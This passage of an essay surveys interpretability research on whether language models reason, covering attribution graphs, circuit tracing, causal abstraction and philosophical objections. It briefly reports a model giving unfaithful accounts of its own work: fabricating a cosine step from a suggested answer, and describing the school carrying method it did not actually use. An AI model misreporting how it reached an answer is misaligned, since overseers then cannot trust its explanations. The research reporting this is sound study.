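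Removing attention heads gave mixed results. In Qwen3-14B, disabling the 64 heads that most clearly gathered information within the facts or the formula lowered accuracy from 95% to 57%, where guessing would give 50%. Disabling 64 heads with no assigned role did not weaken the model's preference for the right answer. But in Mistral 7B, disabling unrelated heads also did serious damage. Llama 3.1 8B started at only about 60% accuracy and fell to 55% whichever group of heads the researchers removed.

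The stages held for 11 rules of logic, for randomly assigned letters and for problems with one or two steps, which is fairly good evidence of a common organisation. But the researchers analysed only pairs of prompts that a model had answered correctly both times. Llama did this for 38% of the pairs, and random guessing would do it for 25%, so a large part of that sample may be lucky guesses. More importantly, the study shows when the MLPs matter but not what they compute. We know roughly how the truth values reach the formula, but not how the model gets from "not A or not B" to "true".

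Two earlier studies that Chen and colleagues discuss looked at narrower tasks. Guan Zhe Hong and colleagues found four types of attention head in Mistral and Gemma models solving problems that use "implies": heads that locate the rule, move information, process it and select an answer. Geonhee Kim and colleagues found one group of components that retrieves the premises of a syllogism and another that assembles the conclusion. Stored knowledge can override a model's general procedure for syllogisms, so a model might have the components to draw a valid conclusion and still reject it because it sounds false.

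### How to draw a graph of a model's computation

Chen and colleagues knew what problem the models were solving, so they could design their tests around it. A more ambitious method starts with an ordinary prompt and tries to map what the model does with it. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) do this by building a replacement model, a partial copy whose parts are easier to label.

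They replace the MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder. A sparse autoencoder learns to reproduce a set of activations, whereas a transcoder learns to produce the MLPs' output from their input. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and every later one. If a(i) lists the feature activations at layer i, the reconstructed MLP output at layer n is

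ŷ(n) = W(1→n) a(1) + W(2→n) a(2) + … + W(n→n) a(n),

where W(i→n) is the learned matrix from the features of layer i to the output of layer n. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises using many features at once. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the largest transcoder had 30 million features.

The best copy of a smaller, 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on only 50% of the test prompts. These prompts were fairly hard, because Ameisen and colleagues had left out those where the original was more than 80% confident. To correct the copy's errors on a particular prompt, they add back the difference between each reconstruction and the real MLP output. They call these corrections error nodes, and nobody can interpret them. They also keep the attention weights from the original run. The corrected copy then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt.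 Because these steps guarantee the match, it isn't evidence that the two reach the output in the same way.

With attention fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another is easy to calculate:

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t),

where a(s) is how active the first feature is and w(s→t) is the strength of the connection. If a Texas feature has an activation of 2 and a connection of 1.5 to a feature for saying "Austin" (made-up numbers), it contributes 3. Adding up all such contributions gives the second feature's total input. The result is an attribution graph, with features and error nodes as points and these contributions as arrows.

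The graph for a short prompt can have millions of arrows. Pruning typically removes nine-tenths of the points and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%, but hundreds of points may remain, and researchers then group similar ones by hand. The graph also doesn't show why an attention head attended to one word and not another. It is therefore a hypothesis, which researchers test by intervening on the original model and checking whether it behaves as the graph predicts. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published all come from that quarter.

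### From Dallas to Austin

For the Dallas prompt, the graph shows features for Dallas activating features for Texas. Features for "capital" activate features for naming a capital, and these combine with the Texas features to promote "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues then suppressed each group of features in Claude 3.5 Haiku itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected those for naming a capital, and the model gave the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model continued with something that wasn't a capital.

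In the best test, the researchers ran a similar prompt about Oakland and noted which features represented California. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". If it had only memorised that "Austin" follows "Dallas" in sentences of this kind, replacing the Texas features should have made no difference. Swapping in places that aren't American states also changed the answer, but some of these swaps needed a stronger intervention.

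So the model does use Texas as an intermediate step. But the graph also contains direct connections from Dallas to Austin. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model uses two-step reasoning and a shortcut at the same time. Both favour Austin in this example, so we can't tell from the answer alone that the model used both.

The model has stored the facts that Dallas is in Texas and that Austin is the capital of Texas, and neither would help it answer a question about Peru. But the way it combines these facts carries over to other cases, since the same step from state to capital worked when the researchers supplied a different state.

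Arora and colleagues found similar steps in a different model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, without training a transcoder. They estimated each neuron's contribution by multiplying its activation by a gradient, which measures how much a small change in that activation would change the output. For the Dallas question, 257 neurons passed their threshold. They picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups: Dallas, state, Texas, capital, naming a capital, and saying "Austin". Changing the activations of any group except "state" changed the model's top answer, and suppressing the Texas group led the model to name other states' capitals.

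One neuron in layer 23 had a particularly large effect. In most of the 50 questions of this type, turning it up or down could switch the model's first choice from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas". The effect held across many states, which suggests that this neuron contributes to the step from a state to its capital.

The agreement between the two studies is encouraging, since they used different models and different units. But their results aren't fully independent, because Arora and colleagues chose the 23 neurons with the earlier six groups in mind. The labels are also rough. One of the two neurons in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston, and the other to various places in Texas. The simplified picture also leaves out 234 neurons that passed the threshold.

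### Opposites, rhymes and sums

Swapping features can also show how widely a procedure applies. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features they grouped as multilingual, 20 were active in all three versions. When the researchers replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" taken from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym in whichever language it was using. Replacing features for smallness with features for heat made it give the opposite of "hot". The operation, the word and the language can therefore be changed one at a time, although the synonym features had to be set to about six times their normal strength.

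In the rhyming case, the model was given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before it had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected it to choose a rhyme when it reached the last word. The "rabbit" features also helped it choose the word "like" earlier in that line, so the model was planning the line around an ending it had already selected.

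The researchers tested this by adding a feature for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 other poems. In 70% of cases the new line ended with the added word, and the rest of the line usually made sense with it. After a line about the moon's "gentle light", for example, the model wrote about a meadow's "verdant green", although that doesn't rhyme. Adding the feature at any other position had no effect. But they found such planning features in only about half the poems they examined. Either the model sometimes improvises, or the transcoder missed some of the features.

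To add 36 and 59, the model uses two paths at once. One adds approximate values and gets a sum near 92. The other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the sum ends in 5. Together they give the correct answer, 95, because it is the only number near 92 that ends in 5. When researchers asked the model how it had done this, it wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. That is the method taught in school, which the model presumably learned to describe from its training text.

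The last-digit path contains a memorised table, which the model also uses in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. The same feature for 6 + 9 was active in a table of astronomical measurements, where an observation began at minute 6 and lasted about 39 minutes, and in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to work out the year of publication. Counting from 1959, volume 36 gives 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 + 9 with one for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. This is good evidence that the model reuses one small step for many purposes.

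### Many narrow rules, and answers without the middle step

The method for 36 + 59 could be called a procedure or a set of tricks. Valle and Reid cite work by Nikankin and colleagues, who concluded that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", as Othello-GPT does when it works out the board. One rule might cover sums near 92, and another numbers ending in 9. Together, such rules can answer many sums correctly without any single step that works for all numbers. The network that adds on a circle instead uses one formula for every case.

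The line between memorising and reasoning isn't sharp, though. People also memorise that 6 plus 9 is 15, then use that fact in a method that works for numbers of any length. The important difference is how far the method extends. A model that relies on separate rules for different ranges should get worse on numbers larger than those common in its training data, while a model with a general method for carrying digits should still get them right, apart from occasional slips.

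*Opening the Black Box*, a survey of research on multi-step reasoning (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), describes a more damaging shortcut. In one study, models learned to treat every arithmetic operation as if the order of the numbers didn't matter, which works for 3 + 5 but not for 3 − 5. The models did well on problems in a fixed format, but their performance collapsed when the researchers shuffled the premises.

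The same survey covers several studies of two-step questions like the Dallas one. In one, Yang and colleagues checked whether a model represented the middle item, such as Texas, before it answered. It did on some questions, but on others, where the first and last items are closely associated, it went straight to the answer with no sign of the middle one. When the researchers removed the questions that allowed such shortcuts, performance fell by nearly a factor of three. A model that scored 60% on all the two-step questions, for example, would score little more than 20% on those that require both steps.

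That large drop is a reason to be wary of tests that count only right answers. The models still answered some of the harder questions, though, so the drop doesn't show that they can't take both steps. Biran and colleagues found that early layers usually identify the middle item and later layers use it to find the answer. In many of the failures, the model identified the middle item too late, when few layers remained for the second step. When the researchers copied the activations from a later layer back into an earlier one and let the model continue, some of the wrong answers became right, because these models had the knowledge for both steps but had run out of layers to use it.

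Models also fail for other reasons. An earlier study found that Llama 2 models reliably recalled the middle item but often didn't use it for the second step. In another study, the model represented the middle item so strongly that it gave that item as its answer, as if it had replied "Texas" when asked for the capital.

*Feature Resemblance* (Xu, Yan and Zhang, 2026) offers a possible reason why models don't always combine two stored facts. It proves that, in a simplified transformer, a property learned for one thing transfers to another if training has given the two similar representations. Suppose a model learns that robins and finches both have feathers, and then that robins are birds. It can then treat finches as birds, because it already represents the two alike. If it learns these facts in the reverse order, it can remember them all without inferring that finches are birds. Two-step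 recall is a special case of the theory, and depends on training data that explicitly links the middle item to itself. Experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters broadly agreed with the theory, but the proofs apply only to the simplified transformer.

### Two routes to one answer

Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku used several paths for almost every prompt they studied. When asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, it used one path from Jordan to basketball and another, activated by the word "sport", that promotes the names of sports in general. Beckmann and Queloz take such results to show that models keep simpler mechanisms alongside sophisticated ones. The variable-tracking network is the best evidence for this, because researchers watched the general procedure develop on top of the shortcut during training.

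This weakens some familiar arguments about reasoning. A sceptic who finds a shortcut hasn't shown that the model lacks a general procedure, because both may be active or the shortcut may have produced the answer first. Even when someone does find a general procedure, the model may not rely on it for every similar question. The Dallas question depends only partly on the two-step route, but a question about an obscure town may depend on it entirely, because there is no direct association to use.

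Disabling the general route may also leave the answer unchanged if the shortcut is enough by itself, so an unchanged answer doesn't show that the model lacks a general route. A better test uses a problem on which the two routes lead to different answers, such as a program whose first line contains the wrong number, so that we can see which route determined the model's answer.

### How far tracing reaches

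In nearly all these experiments, the model had to answer without writing out any steps. Reasoning models do write out steps, and Pan and colleagues describe some research on what happens inside a model as it uses its own text. Cabannes and colleagues found "iteration heads", which are attention heads that attend to the result of the previous written step and carry it into the next one. For example, a model that is counting attends to "Step 4" when it writes "Step 5". This is what we would expect to find if the written steps serve as memory.

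Tracing can also show that a written step did not come from the calculation it describes. Claude 3.5 Haiku had to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and the prompt included a suggested answer of 4. The model wrote 0.8 for the cosine, and the graph showed that it got this number by dividing 4 by 5.

However, an attribution graph covers only how a model produces a single token. A chain of thought with 12,000 tokens would need 12,000 graphs, and someone would still have to work out how they fit together. Methods that use ordinary neurons don't require training a transcoder, and Arora and colleagues have since built an automated system for tracing and describing circuits. They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still contains too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

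The models in these studies are also much weaker than the best ones. Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Haiku in October 2024, and the open models that Chen, Arora and their colleagues traced have at most 14 billion parameters. None of them could have proved the Unique Games Conjecture, and outsiders can't trace the systems that solve such problems because the companies that make them don't publish their weights. A mechanism found in a small model may not exist in a larger one.

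There is some evidence that the broad methods carry over. Chen and colleagues cite research by Tigges and colleagues, who found that the attention heads that perform a task can change with training and model size while the overall algorithm stays the same. Lindsey and colleagues also compared Claude 3.5 Haiku with a smaller model by translating paragraphs and counting how many features stayed active across languages. More did in Haiku, especially between languages with different alphabets. This suggests that larger models have more general representations, but we can't infer from it how often they use a general procedure when a shortcut would work.

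## Why does knowing the parts not settle whether the model reasons?

Even if researchers overcame these limits and produced a complete diagram of a leading model, with every neuron and feature correctly labeled, they would still have to describe the procedure that the parts carry out together and then decide whether it counts as reasoning.

The vision scientist David Marr separated questions like these into three levels. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) applies them to computer chips and brains. At the computational level, we ask what problem a system solves. At the algorithmic level, we ask what steps it takes and what internal representations it uses. At the implementation level, we ask what physical parts carry out those steps. A mechanical cash register and an electronic one both add up prices, so they match at the computational level. They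 differ at the algorithmic level because the mechanical one uses decimal digits and the electronic one uses binary, and at the implementation level because the first uses gears and the second uses transistors.

In a language model, we can treat the neurons and their connections as the implementation. "This neuron responds to Texas" is a claim at that level. It becomes part of an algorithmic claim once researchers show that later layers use the neuron's activation as information about Texas. "This circuit composes two facts" is an algorithmic claim about one type of question. "The model reasons" is harder to place because the level depends on how reasoning is defined. For Shea, or for Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, it is a claim about the kind of algorithm the model runs. Someone who defines reasoning by the problems a system can solve would place it at the computational level. The Taking Condition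 also requires beliefs, which don't belong to any one level.

### The same features with different rules

A correct list of features doesn't tell us what rule combines them. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) discusses a task that psychologists use to test abstract thought in children and animals. The subject sees two pairs of pictures. The right answer is "yes" if the pictures match in both pairs or in neither, and "no" if they match in only one. The answer is "yes" for two diamonds followed by two smiling faces, and also for a diamond and a circle followed by a smile and a frown.

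Suppose two systems have the same two features. F1 is 1 when the first pair matches and 0 otherwise, and F2 does the same for the second pair. System A answers "yes" when F1 and F2 are equal. System B answers "yes" only when both are 1.

| First pair | Second pair | F1 | F2 | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches | Matches | 1 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Matches | Differs | 1 | 0 | No | No |
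| Differs | Matches | 0 | 1 | No | No |
| Differs | Differs | 0 | 0 | Yes | No |

If every test problem contains at least one matching pair, the systems give the same answers with the same activations. A probe can read F1 and F2 in both, and changing either feature can change the answer in both. The systems would give different answers to a problem with two mismatched pairs. An intervention can also distinguish them. When only the first pair matches, setting F1 to 0 switches System A to "yes" and leaves System B at "no". Setting F2 to 1 instead makes both answer "yes", so it doesn't distinguish them. An experimenter already needs to have both rules in mind to choose the right intervention.

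Finding the rule for one task also shows little about other tasks. If a child who passes with shapes and faces has learned System A's rule in general, she should also pass when the second pair consists of arrows pointing up or down. If she fails, Geiger and colleagues would conclude that her internal state for the second pair stands for sameness only within some limited domain. Similarly, the circuit that leads from Dallas to Austin shows how a model finds some state capitals, but not what it would do with a conditional about florps.

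Finally, we can know a whole procedure and still disagree about whether it is reasoning. We know everything about System A, which makes three comparisons and stops, so only a decision about what reasoning is could settle whether it reasons. If its comparisons work for any pictures, the procedure is non-content-specific in Shea's sense. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum would ask for states with sentence-like parts, but F1 is a single number. The Taking Condition would also exclude the system. Yet Geiger and colleagues report that people and chimpanzees pass this test and other primates have not, which is why psychologists have treated it as a sign of abstract thought.

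### Neuroscience methods on a computer chip

Jonas and Kording tested what we can learn from parts by studying a system that engineers already understood completely, the MOS 6502 processor used in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Other people had photographed the chip under a microscope and reconstructed its 3,510 transistors and all their connections accurately enough for a simulated copy to run video games. Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours and analysed it with standard neuroscience methods. The simulation was too slow to play the games, so they studied the chip only while each game was starting.

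In one experiment, researchers removed a chip's transistors one at a time and checked whether each of three games, including Donkey Kong, still started. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. The other 385 were each necessary for only one or two of the games. The transistors form simple circuits, such as adders, that any program can use, but a researcher who didn't know how the chip worked might call some of those 385 "Donkey Kong transistors".

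Recordings were misleading too. The activity of a few transistors closely followed the brightness of the last pixel drawn on the screen, although none of them had any direct role in setting it. Jonas and Kording suspect that the activity and the brightness both changed with the stage of the game.

Jonas and Kording's removal results were correct, since Donkey Kong does need those transistors. But it would be a mistake to infer what a transistor does from what stops working without it. The same applies to a set of neurons whose removal lowers a model's score on reasoning questions. Jonas and Kording think they would have learned more from removal if the chip had repeated one operation, such as a single sum. Interpretability researchers can often arrange something like that by writing prompts for one narrow task. They can also swap activations between runs, which Jonas and Kording didn't try.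 Their study is a good argument against relying on removal and correlation, but not against reverse-engineering in general.

### Testing whether a network implements an algorithm

The most developed method for getting from parts to a procedure is called causal abstraction. It turns the swapping experiments described earlier into a formal test of whether a network implements a given algorithm. The researcher writes the algorithm as a set of variables with rules connecting them, such as F1, F2 and the answer in System A. They also need a mapping, τ, that translates the network's activations into values of those variables, and a second mapping, ω, that translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. The network L implements the algorithm H if, for every intervention i that the mapping covers,

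τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i)).

If we intervene on the network, run it and translate the result, we must always get the same result as when we make the corresponding change to the algorithm and run that.

Geiger and colleagues describe a small network built by hand for the task with two pairs. Each picture is a number, 0 or 1. Two neurons compute ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). Both are zero if the first two pictures match, and one is positive if they differ. The mapping therefore sets F1 to 1 when the two neurons are equal and to 0 otherwise.

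If the input is 1, 1, 0, 1, the first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the answer is "no". The two neurons have the values (0, 0). In another run, the first pair is 0, 1 and the neurons have the values (0, 1). We copy the second run's values into the first run. The corresponding change in the algorithm is to switch F1 from 1 to 0, so it treats both pairs as mismatched and answers "yes". The network passes if it now answers "yes" too. Researchers repeat this with many pairs of inputs and report the interchange intervention accuracy, which is the share of swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree.

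A trained network rarely keeps each variable in its own neurons. In an earlier study of networks trained on this task, Geiger and others couldn't match groups of neurons to F1 and F2 directly. They succeeded after rotating the activation space so that each variable corresponded to certain directions. They found the rotation with an automatic search that repeatedly adjusted it to make the swaps turn out as the algorithm predicts.

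*Causal Abstraction* (2023), which develops the theory in full, warns against "just-so" stories about a model that are unrelated to its internal workings. Two results from 2025 suggest that passing the test doesn't rule out such stories.

### Too many explanations

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, checked whether a network has only one correct explanation, using networks small enough to try every possible explanation. One network computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. There are several ways to compute this. One is to check that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true. Another is to check whether the first is true without the second, or the second without the first.

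The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each. Méloux and colleagues found 85 different parts of it that each computed the function perfectly without the rest. On average, they could consistently interpret each part as about 536 different arrangements of logic gates, for a total of 45,543 explanations. They also tested two candidate algorithms and found 159 ways to map them onto the network with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including at least one for each algorithm.

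When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number, up to about four functions. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) also notes that there can be more than one valid mapping between a given network and a given algorithm.

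These networks had only four possible inputs apart from some added noise, so there were very few cases that could rule out rival explanations. A language model receives far more varied inputs, which should eliminate many candidates, though nobody has shown that only one would remain. For our question, the number of explanations matters less than how they differ. Both ways of computing "exclusive or" apply a logical rule, so we wouldn't need to choose between them to decide whether the network follows a rule. We would need to choose if one explanation were a rule and the other a list of stored answers.

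That can happen if we allow a complicated mapping. Suppose a System C computes F1, whether the first pair of pictures matches, but doesn't use it to answer. Instead, it looks up all four pictures in a table with 16 entries. It has no feature for the second pair, but F2 can be calculated from F1 and the answer, because the second pair matches exactly when F1 is 1 and the answer is "yes", or F1 is 0 and the answer is "no". With a mapping that performs this calculation, System C implements the same algorithm as System A. To change F1 in System C, the experimenter has to replace the rule that produces the answer, which is a much stranger intervention than swapping an activation. Geiger and colleagues discuss a system with this structure and accept that it implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, though they doubt that the algorithm explains the system's success.

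*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved a much more general result. If the mapping can be any reversible function of a layer's activations, then under a few assumptions, any algorithm for a task can be mapped perfectly onto any network that solves it. The main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations at every layer, that every layer has activations that lead to each possible output, and that the network is large enough for the algorithm to fit. Roughly, the activations then identify the input, so the mapping can compute the value each variable should have, even if the network doesn't. The mapping can also pick activations that lead to whatever output the algorithm requires.

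Sutter and colleagues' experiments went further than their proof, because they included networks that couldn't do the task. In one task, a model reads about two friends, Juana and Kristi, who find a mango, and should complete "Kristi gave it to" with "Juana". The researchers took Pythia language models whose parameters were still random and trained a flexible mapping between their activations and a simple algorithm for the task. The mapping reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy. These models had learned nothing, so a perfect score can't by itself show that a model has learned an algorithm.

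The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle raised this problem decades ago, arguing that almost any object implements almost any program if any mapping from physical states to computational states is allowed. David Chalmers replied that the object's parts must also have the right causal relations to each other. Sutter and colleagues' proof shows that even a causal requirement isn't enough if the mapping is unrestricted.

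### Limits on the mapping

The obvious remedy is to allow only simple mappings, such as rotations. In the experiments with names, linear mappings approached a perfect score only when the model was fully trained, and their scores roughly followed the model's own accuracy, as we would want from a test of what the model has learned. But Sutter and colleagues say they can't justify the restriction in principle, and linear mappings sometimes scored higher than the model. Researchers have also found small recurrent networks that store sequences in a clearly non-linear way. Geiger and colleagues knew of no such case for a causal variable in a large pretrained language model, so the restriction is a reasonable bet for now.

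Another remedy is to test the mapping on new cases. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, their flexible mapping failed on the new names. Geiger and colleagues make success on new cases the main requirement for a good explanation. In their view, we rarely want to explain only the behaviour we have already observed, and a contrived mapping gives us no basis for predicting what happens on the next input. For example, if we replace the faces with arrows, System A needs only to compare the arrows, while System C needs new entries in its table.

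Méloux and colleagues suggest we may not need a single explanation. Classical mechanics has two formulations that describe the world differently but make the same predictions, and physicists use whichever is convenient. Having two explanations of a model is fine if we want to predict or control it, but less satisfying if one implies that the model infers and the other that it looks things up.

The triviality result concerns mappings that researchers train to make the swaps succeed, so it applies less to experiments whose features were trained for another purpose. Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas features with California features, and the model answered "Sacramento". Those features came from a dictionary trained to reproduce the model's MLP outputs, not to produce that answer. The features' labels could still be wrong, but the swap's success is harder to attribute to the mapping.

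### What internal evidence can decide

Internal evidence can still help answer whether a model reasons. Once researchers have specified which procedures would count as reasoning, they can intervene on the model's internals to find out which procedure it uses, even if the candidates give the same answers on every available test. For this reason, Millière and Buckner recommend combining such interventions with carefully designed behavioural experiments.

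Internal evidence can also predict when a model will fail. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) studied five tasks for which researchers had already found at least part of the mechanism. One task is to decide whether a price falls between two others. The known procedure compares the price with the lower limit and with the upper limit, then combines the results. Huang and colleagues changed details that shouldn't matter, such as replacing the dollar sign with the Turkish lira sign. The model made more mistakes, and they tried to predict which answers would be wrong.

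Their best method checks whether the model is still using its usual procedure. Suppose it answers "yes" to a question in lira. The researchers copy the activations that normally hold the comparison results from this run into runs on several ordinary questions that the model is known to get right. If those runs now produce "yes" too, the answer probably came from the usual comparisons. If they don't, something else produced it, and it is more likely to be wrong.

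Huang and colleagues measured how well each method ranked right answers above wrong ones. On the altered questions, their method did about 14% better on average than earlier ones, including the model's own confidence and probes trained without regard to what the model uses. This is a practical reply to the worry about just-so stories, because a story unconnected to the model's workings shouldn't help predict its mistakes. However, the method works only where someone has already identified the procedure. It also predicts only whether an answer is right, and a model can be reliably right for reasons that some philosophers wouldn't call inference.

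### Three tiers of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz connect internal structure to a psychological term, though their term is "understanding". They start from the idea, common among philosophers, that to understand something is to grasp how its parts or aspects are connected. They distinguish three kinds of understanding according to what a model connects.

Conceptual understanding connects different appearances of the same thing, as the Golden Gate Bridge feature does for mentions and pictures of the bridge. Understanding of the state of the world connects features to represent facts, such as that Michael Jordan plays basketball, and keeps track of facts that change. Principled understanding connects many facts through a compact rule, as in the network that learned to add on a circle.

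The tiers help researchers decide what to look for. They also fit the finding that models use several mechanisms at once, since Beckmann and Queloz ask which mechanism handles a given task instead of assigning a whole model to one tier. They add that a model that still uses shortcuts is less trustworthy than its best mechanism would suggest.

But the tiers don't define reasoning, and Beckmann and Queloz treat understanding as a different achievement from abstract, general-purpose reasoning. A model could have the first two kinds of understanding and answer every question by lookup, because a stored link from Michael Jordan to basketball is enough for the second. The third is closer to what Shea means by non-content-specific computation. Even so, a network that can only add numbers on a circle has a compact rule, and many people would hesitate to say it understands arithmetic. Whether we find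 a compact rule in a network also depends partly on which mappings we allow.

### From concepts to propositions

Chalmers thinks interpretability research has concentrated too much on single concepts. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025), he argues that we also need to know which propositions a model represents and what attitude it has to each. If the features for "kill" and "humans" are both active, the model might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even if we knew it represented an earthquake in a certain city, we would still want to know whether it believed the earthquake had happened, was supposing it for the sake of argument, or had it as a goal. Philosophers call beliefs, suppositions and desires propositional attitudes.

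This matters for reasoning because premises and conclusions are propositions. A feature for rain and a feature for wet streets are not enough to identify a premise, since the model might be representing that rain makes streets wet, that it rained, or that it didn't rain. In the florp problem, the relevant attitude would be supposition.

Chalmers's long-term goal is a "thought log", a running list of a system's attitudes. For a chess program, it might record the goal of winning, a judgement (with probability 0.8) that moving the queen to f8 will win, and then the goal of making that move. A complete log could be infinite, because anyone who believes that it is raining arguably also believes that it is raining or snowing, that it is raining or Tuesday, and so on. He therefore suggests recording only attitudes that are active at the time or especially important.

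Current methods are a long way from this. Sparse autoencoders mostly find concepts. A chain of thought is already in sentences, but it can be incomplete or wrong about what caused the answer. In one experiment, researchers edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and it then advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome. But when given the words "Rome has a tower called", it didn't continue with the Eiffel Tower, so the edit hadn't given it a robust belief. Feng and colleagues got closer to reading whole propositions. They used one probe to find names, another to find countries and a third to find which name went with which country, and could then read off, for example, that Greg lives in Italy. Their method only works for types of fact they chose in advance.

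Critics could object that only minds have beliefs and desires, and that language models don't have minds. Chalmers replies that we can define broader attitudes that don't require a mind. In this broader sense, even a thermostat represents a temperature and has a goal. The project can then go ahead without settling whether models have minds, but its results are less informative for anyone who accepts the Taking Condition. Finding that a model has a belief about rain in this broader sense wouldn't show that it takes the rain to support a conclusion.

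Others may object that beliefs and desires are crude categories, invented for people, that may fit AI systems badly. Chalmers accepts that researchers may have to refine or replace them, but he thinks we will still need something like goals and models of the world to explain why a system acts as it does. The content of a belief may also depend on a system's surroundings. On a popular view, a thought is about water only if the thinker has the right connection to actual water, so evidence from inside the system could not fully identify what the thought is about. Chalmers suggests including facts about the environment where they are available, or settling for a description such as "the clear liquid around here".

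The part of Chalmers's proposal closest to reasoning is what he calls reason logging. It would add a link to the log whenever one attitude plays a substantial role in producing another. In the rain example, the log would contain the judgement that it rained, the judgement that the streets are wet, and a link from the first to the second. But a mere association between rain and wet streets would produce the same log. He also proposes recording the mechanism behind each attitude, and we would need that record to tell whether the conditional helped produce the conclusion.

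## Is "can it reason?" the right question to ask?

Even a complete log of this kind wouldn't settle whether the model reasons, and some critics think the question itself is flawed. They raise at least four separate objections, some stronger than others.

### Do submarines swim?

Dijkstra (1984), in *The threats to computing science*, told a conference of computer scientists that whether machines can think is "about as relevant as the question of whether Submarines Can Swim". He was criticizing Alan Turing, who had looked for criteria to settle the question, and he thought the founders of computing had left the young field confused about its subject. English speakers don't usually say that submarines swim, but saying so wouldn't change how submarines move through water.

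The comparison works because people who disagree about whether a submarine swims still agree about how it moves. People who disagree about whether language models reason often disagree about more than the word. For example, Kambhampati's retrieval hypothesis predicts failures on some easy problems that a model with general procedures should solve.

We can find out how much of a dispute is verbal by having both sides state their views without the word "reason" and seeing what they still disagree about. An experiment can help if they make different predictions about how the model will handle new problems, but no experiment on the model will settle a disagreement that is only about whether inference requires the reasoner to take the premises to support the conclusion.

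### One answer for many abilities

*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) calls it a misconception that a machine either has a cognitive ability at the human level or lacks it altogether. Its examples include Apple's study of disc puzzles and a 2023 study by Ullman, who changed some standard problems about what other people believe, found that models failed them, and inferred that the models could not reason about other people's beliefs. But people also have cognitive abilities to different degrees, so a significant gap between models and people does not prove that the models lack an ability.

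One defense of the yes-or-no question rests on the word "can". We say somebody can swim once we have seen her swim a length of the pool, even if she would drown in a rough sea. In that sense one good example is enough, and the small network that learned to follow variables through a program is probably one by Shea's standard.

We learn very little from a "yes" of this kind, because the same network kept copying the number on the first line whenever that gave the right answer. A score from 0 to 10 wouldn't describe the network any better, because it has two methods rather than a partial ability to follow variables. We need to know which method determines its answer to which problems.

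### Different standards for successes and failures

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, object that critics hold models to a standard that people would fail. They call it a fallacy to infer from poor performance that an ability is missing. Eight-year-olds contradict themselves, make things up and walk off mid-conversation, and nobody concludes that they have no beliefs. Aliens with perfect recall would make the same mistake if they decided that humans have no minds because we can't remember what happened 742 days ago.

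One of their cases is the riddle of the farmer who has to ferry a fox, a chicken and a bag of grain across a river, one at a time. ChatGPT solved it, but when told that the boat could hold everything at once, it gave the same series of crossings, which still works but is unnecessary. A person who knew the riddle and read too quickly might do the same. In another case, GPT-4 correctly answered 79% of questions such as who Tom Cruise's mother is, but only 33% of questions that gave the mother's name and asked for her child's. Cappelen and Dever suspect that people have similar trouble, and the researchers who found the effect cite psychological evidence that they do.

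Their best argument is that an eight-year-old will beat a model at some planning tasks and lose to it at others. If a model had to win at all of them to count as a planner, people wouldn't count as planners by the same standard. A critic who thinks only certain tasks matter has to explain why.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that neural networks generalise within the range of their training data but tend to break down outside it, an objection he traces back to 1998 in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs* (Communications of the ACM). In 1999 he published an experiment in which seven-month-old infants extrapolated in a way that standard networks of the time could not. Failures outside the training data deserve special attention because that is where a general procedure and a store of familiar solutions give different results.

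A critic can also apply a single standard and still give successes and failures different weights. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a general procedure solves the familiar river riddle 95% of the time and a stored solution solves it 90% of the time. A success then favours the general procedure by only 95 to 90. Suppose that on the altered riddle the rates are 90% and 10%. A success then favours the general procedure by nine to one, and a failure favours the stored solution by nine to one. The critic can therefore fairly discount a success on the familiar riddle, provided they give full credit for success on the altered one. If they attribute that success to memorisation too, without finding the text the model supposedly memorised, they are no longer testing either explanation.

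### Names that assume the answer

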